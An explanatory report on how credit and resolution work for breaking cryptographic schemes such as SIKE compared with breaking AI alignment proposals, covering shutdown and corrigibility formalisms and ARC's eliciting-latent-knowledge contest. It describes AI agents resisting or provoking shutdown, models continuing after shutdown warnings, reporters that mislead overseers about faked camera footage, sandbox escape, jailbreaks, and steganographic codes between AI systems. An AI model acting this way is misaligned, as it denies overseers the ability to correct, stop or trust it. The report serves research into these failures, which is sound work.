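# Rewards for breaking AI alignment proposals, and why refutations go uncited or unresolved

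## What alignment proposals are, and how breaking a cipher earns credit

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers don't write out a large language model's behaviour line by line. They train it on data and reward some outputs over others, so its behaviour in new situations is hard to predict from its training. The model may, for instance, learn to give answers that look right to the people grading it but are wrong, especially on work that people cannot easily check.

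An alignment proposal is a method or plan for dealing with this. Some proposals are training methods. In the best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Other proposals are theoretical schemes, which researchers can argue over before anyone builds them. In debate, for example, two AI systems take opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and the scheme rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A proposal can also be a whole research plan, such as a laboratory's intention to have today's models help supervise and study their more capable successors.

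Alignment proposals appear as conference papers, reports on laboratories' own websites, and posts on forums such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The comments on a forum post may be the only review it gets.

Alignment proposals can be wrong, and finding out where takes skilled work. A break is a demonstration, checkable by others, that a proposal or safeguard fails at something its authors claimed for it. In alignment, a break can be anything from a hypothetical counterexample to a prompt that makes a deployed model misbehave. The word comes from cryptography, where researchers build careers on breaking each other's ciphers. Does someone who finds a flaw in an alignment proposal earn anything comparable? And once the flaw is public, does anyone settle whether it is real? Some money is available, from the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) to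 the bounties that AI companies pay for defeating their safeguards. Judging whether these rewards are comparable requires knowing what a cryptographer gets for a break.

### The break of SIKE

In cryptography, designers usually publish a scheme with a precise claim about its security. Another researcher earns credit by finding an attack that anyone can run and publishing it at a leading venue, and the designers then withdraw the scheme. In one case from 2022, all of these steps took place in under a year.

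SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) was a key-exchange scheme, a procedure that lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. David Jao and Luca De Feo devised its underlying protocol, SIDH, in 2011. According to Microsoft's project page, *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation (SIKE)*, researchers at Amazon, Microsoft Research, Texas Instruments, several universities and elsewhere developed SIKE from SIDH. They entered it in the competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in 2016 to choose encryption that would withstand quantum computers. SIKE advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022.

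SIKE uses elliptic curves, which are curves with equations such as y² = x³ + x and a rule for adding two points to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one such curve to another that preserves this addition. In SIKE, one party, conventionally called Bob, picks a secret isogeny φ from a public curve E₀ to a new curve E, and publishes E. Finding φ from the two curves appears to be hard, even for a quantum computer. Bob also publishes where φ sends certain points of E₀, because the two parties could not arrive at the same key from the curves alone.

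SIKE's designers claimed that it met the formal definition of security that NIST applied. Roughly, an attacker who may ask for the decryption of any other message must still be unable to tell the real shared key from a random one. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, treat this definition as sufficient for any general-purpose scheme of this type. NIST also set five categories of strength, and the smallest version of SIKE, SIKEp434, aimed at the first. According to the slides for Castryck and Decru's later conference talk (2023), the best generic attack previously available on an ordinary computer needed a number of steps that grew with the fourth root of p, the large prime number on which the scheme runs. For SIKEp434 that is about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, far beyond any computer. Anyone who recovered Bob's secret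 in a practical amount of time would therefore have refuted the claim, with no room for argument about what the designers had meant.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven, did this in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, posted on 30 July 2022. Their attack recovers Bob's secret, a whole number that can be written in base 3, a digit or two at a time. The attacker guesses the first digits and tests the guess using a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. From the guess and the points that Bob has announced, the attacker computes a chain of maps that begins by gluing two elliptic curves into a single surface. The last map splits the surface back into two curves if the guess is right. A wrong guess almost certainly won't produce a split, because only about 10 in every p possible end points are split surfaces, and p here has about 130 digits.

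Once a guess passes, the attacker keeps it and moves on to the next digits. The total work is therefore the sum of the work at each step, rather than the product, as it would be in a blind search. The secret in SIKEp434 has 137 base-3 digits, and by the paper's estimate the basic version of the attack needs about 300 tests to find them all.

Castryck and Decru could not yet prove that their method would always be fast. They relied on heuristics and left the discussion of these to a fuller version of the paper. The missing proof hardly mattered, because they attached code for the algebra system Magma that recovered the key. On a single processor core, the code broke SIKEp434 in about 62 minutes and SIKEp751, which aimed at NIST's highest security category, in 20 hours 37 minutes. By the conference version, they had cut the time for SIKEp434 to about ten minutes.

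Others were able to check this at once. Sutherland (2022) used slides dated 1 August, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, to announce a demonstration in which the code would solve a challenge instance in under five minutes. A week later, Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, described a version for SageMath, which is free, whereas Magma requires a licence.

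### What the attackers earned

In the rest of this report, "credit" means the money, publication, citations, reputation and jobs that a researcher can gain from a result. The report uses these five measures to assess the rewards for breaking alignment proposals.

Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) offered $5,000 and $50,000 for solving two toy-sized instances of SIKE, even though Microsoft's own researchers had helped to build the scheme. Microsoft generated both instances during a recorded talk at a NIST conference in June 2021 and published a hash of each answer (a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the answer itself). A correct submission had to match the hash, so no judge had to decide whether it was right, although entrants also had to send a detailed account of their method. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto won the smaller prize in August 2021, but SIKE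 still went on to the next round, because solving a toy instance does not refute a claim about the full-sized scheme. Castryck and Decru claimed the $50,000 on 22 July 2022, eight days before they posted their attack. The challenge offered no prize for the full-sized versions, so they earned nothing extra from Microsoft for the more important half of their work.

The paper appeared at Eurocrypt 2023, one of the main conferences of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), and won the Best Paper Award, according to the IACR's award list. Two related attacks on SIDH, one by Luciano Maino, Chloe Martindale and three co-authors and the other by Damien Robert, received honourable mentions. The conference gave all three papers a joint plenary session (Pope, 2023, *Eurocrypt 2023*). Maino and Martindale had found their attack independently and posted it about a week after Castryck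 and Decru, but they lost little besides the top award by coming second.

A break of this kind earns citations almost automatically. Alagic and colleagues cite the attack paper in NIST's official report when they state that SIKE does not meet the security definition. Rivals cite it too, and Maino, Martindale and their co-authors acknowledge in their abstract that they derived the faster form of their attack from Castryck and Decru's. Anyone explaining why SIKE was abandoned has to mention the paper that broke it. The number of citations therefore also depends a good deal on the target's prominence, and an equally clever attack on an obscure scheme would have drawn fewer.

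Reputation is harder to measure, but the attackers received credit from the first evening. Someone posting as Doge Protocol (2022) shared the paper on NIST's public mailing list, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Fourteen minutes later David Jao, co-inventor of SIDH and a member of the SIKE team, replied that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive" and congratulated its authors. He added that he had been holding back so that they could announce it themselves. In the same thread another cryptographer, Tanja Lange, suggested randomising the starting curve and credited a student with whom she had discussed the idea. Castryck later gave an invited talk on the attack, *Efficient key recovery attacks on SIDH*, at the 2022 Selected Areas in Cryptography conference. Lily Chen, who managed the cryptography group at NIST, the competition's organiser, told FedScoop that the attack was a good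 sign of how seriously researchers were taking the exercise.

The evidence from this case is weakest on jobs. Hiring committees look at publications, prizes and invited talks, so a break like this ought to help a career, but that is an inference from how academic hiring generally works. The nearest thing to direct evidence is the experience of Giacomo Pope, who worked at the security consultancy NCC Group and had trained as a theoretical physicist. Pope says that reimplementing the attack led to his collaboration with Maino and Martindale. The collaboration made him a co-author of one of the two papers with honourable mentions and took him to his first academic cryptography conference. The field thus rewarded him for making the original flaw easier for other people to check, although he had not found it himself.

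These rewards are close to the most a cryptographer can expect. Eurocrypt gave its best-paper award to one of the more than 100 papers it published that year, and very few schemes have a $50,000 prize attached. A fair comparison with alignment depends on whether the same kinds of reward exist there and whether a good break reliably earns some of them, not on whether every critic gets what Castryck and Decru got.

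### How the break settled the matter

The attack also settled whether SIKE was secure, which benefits everyone rather than rewarding anyone in particular. This took a little while because a repair seemed possible. The first version of the attack relied on special knowledge about the starting curve E₀, and Jao pointed out on the first evening that a modified SIKE with a random starting curve might escape it. But he wrote that more analysis was needed and that "attacks always get better, never worse". Eleven days later another cryptographer, Chris Peikert, told the list about a two-page paper that claimed to break the modified version as well.

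The SIKE team then conceded that SIKE and SIDH "are insecure and should not be used", in a statement on NIST's *Round 4 Submissions*, the official page for the remaining candidates. Alagic and colleagues report that attempts to patch the scheme either failed or had weaknesses of their own, and that NIST has eliminated SIKE from the project. Repairing SIKE would have been difficult under the rules anyway, because NIST allowed teams to make only minor changes between rounds.

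The attacks depend on the extra points that Bob publishes. Other schemes built on isogenies survived because they never publish such points, and researchers went on working on them. Pope reports that when people at Eurocrypt asked the three speakers about the future of the area, all of them were excited about using the new techniques to build things.

A refutation that ends this way is resolved, meaning that the target's proponents have withdrawn, repaired or successfully defended it, and the result is on public record. Critics can get credit without resolution, as Udovenko and Vitto did when they collected $5,000 without changing SIKE's standing. A critic could also be right, see the target quietly disappear, and get nothing. The break of SIKE brought both credit and resolution, largely because of what the designers had done beforehand. They had fixed the parameters, accepted a formal definition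 of failure, and submitted to a referee with the power to reject their scheme. An alignment proposal may come with none of these, and then even a critic who has found a real flaw must first persuade people that it counts as one.

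## What counts as breaking an alignment proposal

Breaking an alignment proposal, like breaking SIKE, requires a claim to attack, a threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do), a demonstration that the claim fails, and a test that lets other people confirm the failure. For SIKE, the demonstration was Castryck and Decru's code, and the test was running it.

In alignment, the threat model may describe a misbehaving AI system rather than a human attacker, and the claim is often harder to define precisely. A critique that lacks one of the four parts can still be correct and important, but other people have no agreed way to confirm it.

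People use "break" to mean at least five things: a proof that a formal scheme lacks a property its designers wanted, a hypothetical worst case in which a proposal goes wrong, an attack that gets past a safeguard on a deployed model, an experiment that fails to replicate or turns out to mean something else, and an objection to a premise. These differ in who can check them and in how much of the proposal they leave intact. The proof most resembles breaking a cipher, and one from 2015 is short enough to give in full.

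### A formal scheme and its failure

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an AI agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. The difficulty is that an agent pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. The paper reduces this to an agent with a shutdown button and lists five properties that the agent's utility function (the rule that scores outcomes for it) should have:

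1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to provoke a press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent pursue its normal goal.

In the model, the agent takes a first action, a₁, then observes whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then takes a second action, a₂. There are two utility functions: Uₙ scores the normal goal, and Uₛ rewards shutting down. Uₙ is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they want a button because Uₙ may be wrong.

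The obvious way to combine them, scoring the agent by Uₙ if nobody presses the button and by Uₛ if somebody does, works only if the two scores stay equal as the agent's prospects change. If shutting down scores less than carrying on, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it scores more, the agent gains by provoking a press, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested a way to do this. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. A capable AI would just take control of the detonator, or of the person, unless it was somehow indifferent. Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as one of the four authors, turned the idea into a formula for their model:

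U = Uₙ, if nobody presses the button

U = Uₛ + f(a₁), if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

Here E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] is the score on the normal goal that the agent expects after taking action a₁, supposing that nobody presses the button. The term f is a compensation payment. It gives the agent what it would have expected to earn by carrying on, and takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the two Uₛ terms cancel in expectation and leave E[Uₙ | no press; a₁], which is also what the agent expects if nobody does. It therefore ranks its first actions by a single number:

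V(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁]

This partly works. Once the shutdown button is pressed, f is already fixed, so the agent chooses the second action with the highest Uₛ, which is to shut down. It also won't sacrifice any of its normal goal just to make a press more or less likely.

The failures come from the same formula, because Uₛ has dropped out of V. Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machinery halt when someone presses the button would take an extra minute of work. The agent won't do it, which violates Property 4. Lowering the score Uₛ gives to runaway machinery doesn't help, because f rises by exactly as much as the score falls.

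V also rests on the assumption that nobody will press the button, and the agent can exploit this. In the paper's example, a fair coin is about to land, and Uₙ is 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The agent can either watch or first build a small arm that presses the button on tails.

V(watch) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

V(build the arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

Once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so assuming the button isn't pressed means assuming heads. The coin is still fair, but on tails the arm presses the button and the agent collects its compensation, which f now sets at 10. So the agent builds the arm, and property 3 fails. For the same reason, it would dismantle an existing arm that pressed the button on heads, so property 2 fails too. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever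 things went badly, so that people would press the button.

That leaves property 1 and, on one reading, property 5. Anyone who can work with expected values can confirm the result without special equipment or permission. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a forum post that goes through the paper in plainer notation, stresses that the paper's results follow straightforwardly from maximising expected utility.

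However, the proof refutes only this formula, not the general idea of indifference. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure over sub-agents, although it makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. They also thought that treating the "no press" condition differently might prevent the coin trick. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tested another way of setting the compensation, found that it also failed to preserve shutdown in sub-agents, and suggested an alternative.

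No outsider earned a reward for this break either, because the scheme's proposers broke it themselves in the same paper. They presented the failure as their result and concluded that no solution yet existed. Their list of properties has lasted much better than their formula.

### The shutdown problem since 2015

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. Roughly, agents that prefer their shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and agents that prefer it pressed will try to cause one. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Each theorem rests on explicit conditions, so a designer who wants to be sure an agent will leave the button alone has to make it violate at least one of them.

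In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) then proposed doing that by training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Shutdown makes the agent's run shorter, so such an agent has no preference between an early shutdown and a later one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents and language models along these lines. The agents learned to choose randomly between short and long runs while doing well within each, and this carried over to situations they had not met in training. The language models were small ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to the team's LessWrong post, *Towards shutdownable agents*.

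Two 2025 papers returned to the original list of five properties. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single reward signal can secure all five across a broad class of environments. He instead uses five separate utilities in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and the task last, and claims that this secures all five. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) keeps a single reward. The agent can refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for an action is what it would have expected if it had taken that action and refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts, so it gains nothing by refusing. Hudson claims that this satisfies properties 1, 2, 3 and 5, and that an extension satisfies property 4.

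Nayebi's impossibility result probably doesn't conflict with Hudson's scheme, although it may seem to. The result is about agents that give future rewards some weight, and Hudson's agent gives them none. A reader has to compare the assumptions line by line to reach even this tentative conclusion.

Researchers also disagree about the list itself. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose goal is to be off, which property 3 rules out. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the problem is less serious than it looks, and that an agent with access to its own off-button will push it. A proof that their agent lacks property 3 would not break their proposal, because they never claimed that property.

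### Breaks that need a judge

Many alignment proposals contain no formula from which a critic could derive a failure, but the critic can still invent a case, such as a training run that produces a deceptive model, and ask whether the proposal would still work. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge worked this way. Any careful reader can follow such a counterexample, but someone has to judge whether the proposal permits the imagined case. If it does, the counterexample shows that the proposal can fail, though it may still work in most cases.

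A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, is easier to confirm because anyone with access to the same model can try the same input, at least until the company changes something. People may disagree about whether the output is harmful enough to count. The jailbreak defeats that safeguard on that version of the model, and the company may be able to patch the safeguard without giving up the method behind it.

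People can agree on an experiment's results and still disagree about what they show. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which some leading models kept working after a warning that they were about to be shut down, and a follow-up at Google DeepMind in which clearer instructions made this behaviour disappear. Other researchers with access to the models can rerun both experiments, but neither settles whether the original behaviour was resistance or confusion. Even showing that it was confusion would remove only one piece of evidence from a larger case.

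Objections to premises are the hardest to check. Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Thornley's first theorem but disputes one of its conditions, that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. He argues that in the situations that matter for catastrophe, people will have asked the agent to stop, and that an agent with some regard for people would take the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous and would also mind disobeying. He compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Thornley had argued that training an aversion to tampering would be difficult. Thorstad answers that this training is necessary only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

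Thornley's theorem is true, and the dispute is about whether it describes anything people will build. No calculation will settle this, because it depends on what future agents are like. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the less comfortable conjecture, that agents with settled goals will be the norm, rather than agents that are unsure of their goals and look to humans for guidance. It offers no theorem for this and acknowledges rival views.

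Thorstad treats a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, in the same way. On his reading, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however strange the function is in unfamiliar situations. They can then take each such function that favours shutdown and swap two of its rewards to get one that favours carrying on. Thorstad objects that trained models generalise, and that a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

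Some objections to a premise come with their own proof. The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is a model showing that an agent unsure of its goal can have a reason to let a human switch it off, because it can learn from the human's decision. Garber and colleagues later gave the human and the agent different information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their result: even an agent that shares the human's goals may then resist shutdown. This result is as checkable as the coin and arm examples, but the original theorem is still true. It just applies to fewer situations than a reader might have hoped.

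### Vague plans, unlikely cases and conceded flaws

A proposal can be too vague for anyone to show that it fails. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying capability lets the AI escape it and reach an off-switch.

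One objection is that the AI might be able to manipulate the people it talks to even if it can't escape the inner sandbox. Conitzer answers that the inner sandbox was then too strong, and that its designers should have made manipulation one of the ways out. He could say of any failure that the designers chose the wrong sandbox, so there is no fixed claim to attack until someone specifies a particular one.

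Conitzer openly calls his argument "imprecise and anything but watertight", and he concedes that designers may misjudge which capabilities need a way out. But vagueness makes a plan harder to refute whether or not its author intends it to. To break the plan, a critic must first make it precise, and its author can then disown the precise version. The best targets are the specific claims inside a vague plan. For example, Conitzer suggests a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits the site on the AI's behalf. He reasons that an AI able to manipulate people dangerously could surely get one of them to visit a web page, and a critic could look for a counterexample to that claim.

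Property 4 on the 2015 list has the same problem. Soares and colleagues admitted that they did not know how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its successors obedient. Nayebi and Hudson each claim the property under their own definitions, so a critic has to attack those definitions.

A counterexample can break a proposal even if it may never occur in practice. An engineer is unlikely to meet an AI that builds a small arm to press its own button when a coin lands tails, but this one case refutes the claim that the utility function gives the agent no reason to cause a press. Cryptographers apply the same standard. NIST's definition let the attacker request decryptions freely, which an ordinary eavesdropper can't do, and an attack that relied on those requests would still have counted against SIKE. If a proposal claims only that failures will be rare, a contrived case doesn't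 refute it unless the critic also shows that such cases are common.

Whether Hudson's objection breaks Thornley's proposal depends on this distinction. Thornley's agents ignore the probability of each possible run length, so they give a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command the same weight as a near-certainty. Hudson concludes that the proposal does not ensure corrigibility. A worked example of an agent resisting over a one-in-a-billion chance would break the proposal if Thornley is promising that his agents will never resist, but would only be a reason to ask how often such chances arise if he is promising that they will be safe enough in practice.

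A proposal's threat model limits which failures count as breaking it. Nayebi's guarantees cover only agents that still have the utilities he gave them. He proves that once an adversary can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever misbehave. Hacking one of his agents to make it disobey would therefore not break his proposal, because he had already excluded that case.

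Flaws that a proposal's authors have conceded are harder to classify. Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness separately for each length of run, as the share of the coins it could have collected in that time. Thorstad describes a small grid in which an agent has two moves, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. A conventional agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained by Cullen and colleagues' method presses it only some of the time, so it collects fewer coins on average but still gets the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad can make this loss as large as he likes by putting more coins within reach of the longer run.

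The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't contradict Cullen and colleagues' measurements. As Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote, they had already said that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. His objection leaves their stated result intact but gives a reason to think it matters less than it sounds. It also counts against the broader hope, in Thornley's abstract, that such agents will be useful. A critic in this position can expect limited credit, since the authors can fairly reply that they said it first. But conceding a flaw doesn't fix it, and it may take a critic to show how serious it is.

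A critic may also attack a premise whose weakness the proposer has already conceded. *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that Conitzer's guarantee depends on developers halting work on stronger AI after a system shuts itself down, which no engineer can ensure. Conitzer had already asked whether developers would just strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

Of the five kinds of break, only a proof against a formal scheme can reliably be checked as a cipher break can. A jailbreak comes close while the model stays available and everyone agrees on what counts as harmful output. A worst-case counterexample can be just as checkable, but only if the proposal is precise and claims to work in every case. Reinterpreted experiments and disputed premises leave too much to judgement. But the formal schemes are a long way from use. SIKE was a finished design that people might have deployed, whereas Soares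 and colleagues stressed that they did not expect anyone to fit their shutdown button to a real agent. For the plans that AI developers actually follow, someone will usually have to judge whether a break succeeds.

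## The eliciting-latent-knowledge contest and what it paid for

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, asked the public for help with a problem it had failed to solve. The problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train a model to report what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer. ARC judged the entries largely by how hard it was to find counterexamples to them, and awarded $274,000. Although ARC built the contest around counterexamples, it found most of them itself, and nearly all the credit went to people who proposed strategies.

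### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The building guards a diamond, and an AI operates its machinery. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that this model will score highly.

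Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Two plans might lead to the same footage of a diamond on its pedestal, one because the diamond is safe and the other because someone has swapped in a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. Nothing in the search favors the first plan. But the predictor must in some sense have represented the trick, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. That knowledge is latent because it exists somewhere in the predictor's computation but never reaches the output.

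Developers can try to fix this by adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is easy to spot. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal information into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

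| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain cases like the first two rows, where the reporters agree, but developers need the right answer in the third. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because that reporter copies the mistake.

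To make the problem precise, Christiano and his co-authors suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. Translating from the predictor's net to the human's would then be easy, because one could search the points for the diamond. But a predictor could divide up the world in a way that has no simple relation to human concepts, which the report calls an ontology mismatch. Direct translation could then be so complicated that training produces the human simulator instead, because it is easier to learn.

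### How the builder and breaker play

ARC's research method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, such as one where the predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's situation is implausible or inconsistent. If the argument works, the breaker has to find another situation. Otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

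A single failure rules out a strategy, however unlikely the situation. The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. For example, it counts as a failure if a model predicts footage of a convincing fake and still reports that the diamond is in the room. Disputes over what exactly counts as tampering don't qualify.

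Christiano and colleagues play both builder and breaker over several rounds. In one, the builder proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool human observers, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer happens not to consider. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as a human would but checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter passes the new training but still misses any trick that depends on physics no human knows.

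The builder then proposes AI assistants that do science to expand human knowledge. The breaker replies that ordinary training might discover some facts far more efficiently than any experiments and arguments that people can follow. Assistants able to explain everything the predictor has learned might therefore cost much more to train than the predictor itself. This counts as a failure because the report's goal is a strategy that adds only a little to the cost of training. The worry is that developers would otherwise have a strong incentive to build the unsafe version.

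None of this requires an experiment or much mathematics. Christiano and colleagues usually described both strategies and counterexamples informally, as mathematicians sometimes do with proofs, on the understanding that either side could be required to fill in the details. This makes the game quick but leaves a lot to the judge's discretion.

### The rules

The contest opened this game to outsiders. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised $5,000 for any training strategy that handled all the counterexamples ARC had described so far. An entry only had to force the breaker to find a new counterexample, even if it didn't solve ELK. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. ARC offered intermediate prizes for promising ideas it had already thought of, proposals that came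 with novel counterexamples, and entries that clarified the problem in some other way.

ARC listed nine features that its counterexamples could have. For instance, the translation between the two Bayes nets might be arbitrarily complex, and the human's net might be much simpler than the predictor's. A model might be able to predict what a person would mistakenly believe before it could work out the truth. After successful tampering, the camera and controls might be connected to a convincing simulation, so that no further action would reveal anything wrong. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features or include an argument that some of them were impossible or could not occur together.

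The list could also grow during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample and credit them. Every later entry then had to address that counterexample too, so an idea that could have won $5,000 in January might win nothing in February. ARC had already given $11,000 in retroactive prizes to four people for earlier proposals (David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit) and had added its counterexamples for those proposals to the list.

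Someone who wanted to break proposals could still enter, because ARC allowed entrants to describe a broad approach and then present a new counterexample showing why the whole category couldn't work. This meant they had to supply the target themselves, at least in outline. The rules didn't separately provide for entries that only attacked another entrant's strategy, and entrants mostly couldn't see each other's strategies anyway, because they sent them to ARC in private documents.

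ARC awarded prizes at its own discretion, with no equivalent of the published hashes in Microsoft's SIKE challenge. It admitted that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise", so it offered to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on the right track.

### What ARC paid

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. ARC counted eight winners, although its list contains only seven names, with Jacob Hilton's appearing twice. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board and couldn't receive a prize.

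The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC gave 32 main prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but nobody won the $50,000 prize. The main prizes totalled $250,000, an average of about $7,800. About 28% of proposals earned something, and 16% earned a main prize.

ARC paid about $2,300 per proposal in the first round and about $1,200 per proposal afterwards, assuming the overall total includes the first round, as it appears to. The growing list of counterexamples and a larger number of weak entries may each explain part of the fall. ARC also acknowledged that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

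The contest paid its winners well for their time. Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education but had talked about AI safety for years, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in total. At $15,000, that would have come to between $500 and $750 an hour. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, estimated more cautiously that someone in her position, starting with the finished report, would have a 50% chance of winning $5,000 for about 20 hours of work. That is $125 an hour, before counting any chance of a larger prize. Both knew Christiano and had discussed alignment with him at length, so a stranger should probably have expected less.

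One of the retroactive winners suggested that ARC give a quarter of his prize to Scott Viteri, because he thought he would have been only half as likely to come up with his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He calculated the share using the Shapley value, which divides a reward by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If the idea is worth 1 with both people, ½ with the winner alone and 0 with Viteri alone, then Viteri adds nothing when he joins first and ½ when he joins second, for an average of ¼. The winner believed that ARC had made the transfer, and Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

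### One idea and its counterexamples

The most popular family of winning ideas grew out of a simpler one that earned only honourable mentions. Two situations can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The direct translator gives different answers in the two cases and the human simulator gives the same answer, so perhaps training should reward a reporter whose answers vary more. But the human simulator can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick any story consistent with the footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the idea did not qualify for a main prize.

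The improved version rewards answers that are useful rather than merely varied. Developers train a second AI to do some task with the help of the reporter's answers, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when its answers help. Random stories shouldn't help much, especially if the second AI has limited computing power and can't unscramble them. Alignment Research Center lists 16 winning entries under this heading, out of 29 across all six headings. (One of the 16 was Karnofsky's, which couldn't be paid.)

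The first counterexample is simple steganography, hiding messages in innocent-looking text. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same to a person, but the reporter and the second AI could use the choice between them to carry one bit of information. The reporter can also use questions whose answers the human doesn't know. If there are 20 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "no" nine times out of ten, independently of the others, honest answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or just over 9 bits in all. A reporter that uses the answers as a code, regardless of the truth, can send 20 bits, so it is more useful to the second AI than an honest reporter, even though its answers tell the human nothing.

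ARC thought such channels would almost always be available, so pointing them out added no real assumption about the world. A proposal defeated by this counterexample received an honourable mention and $1,000.

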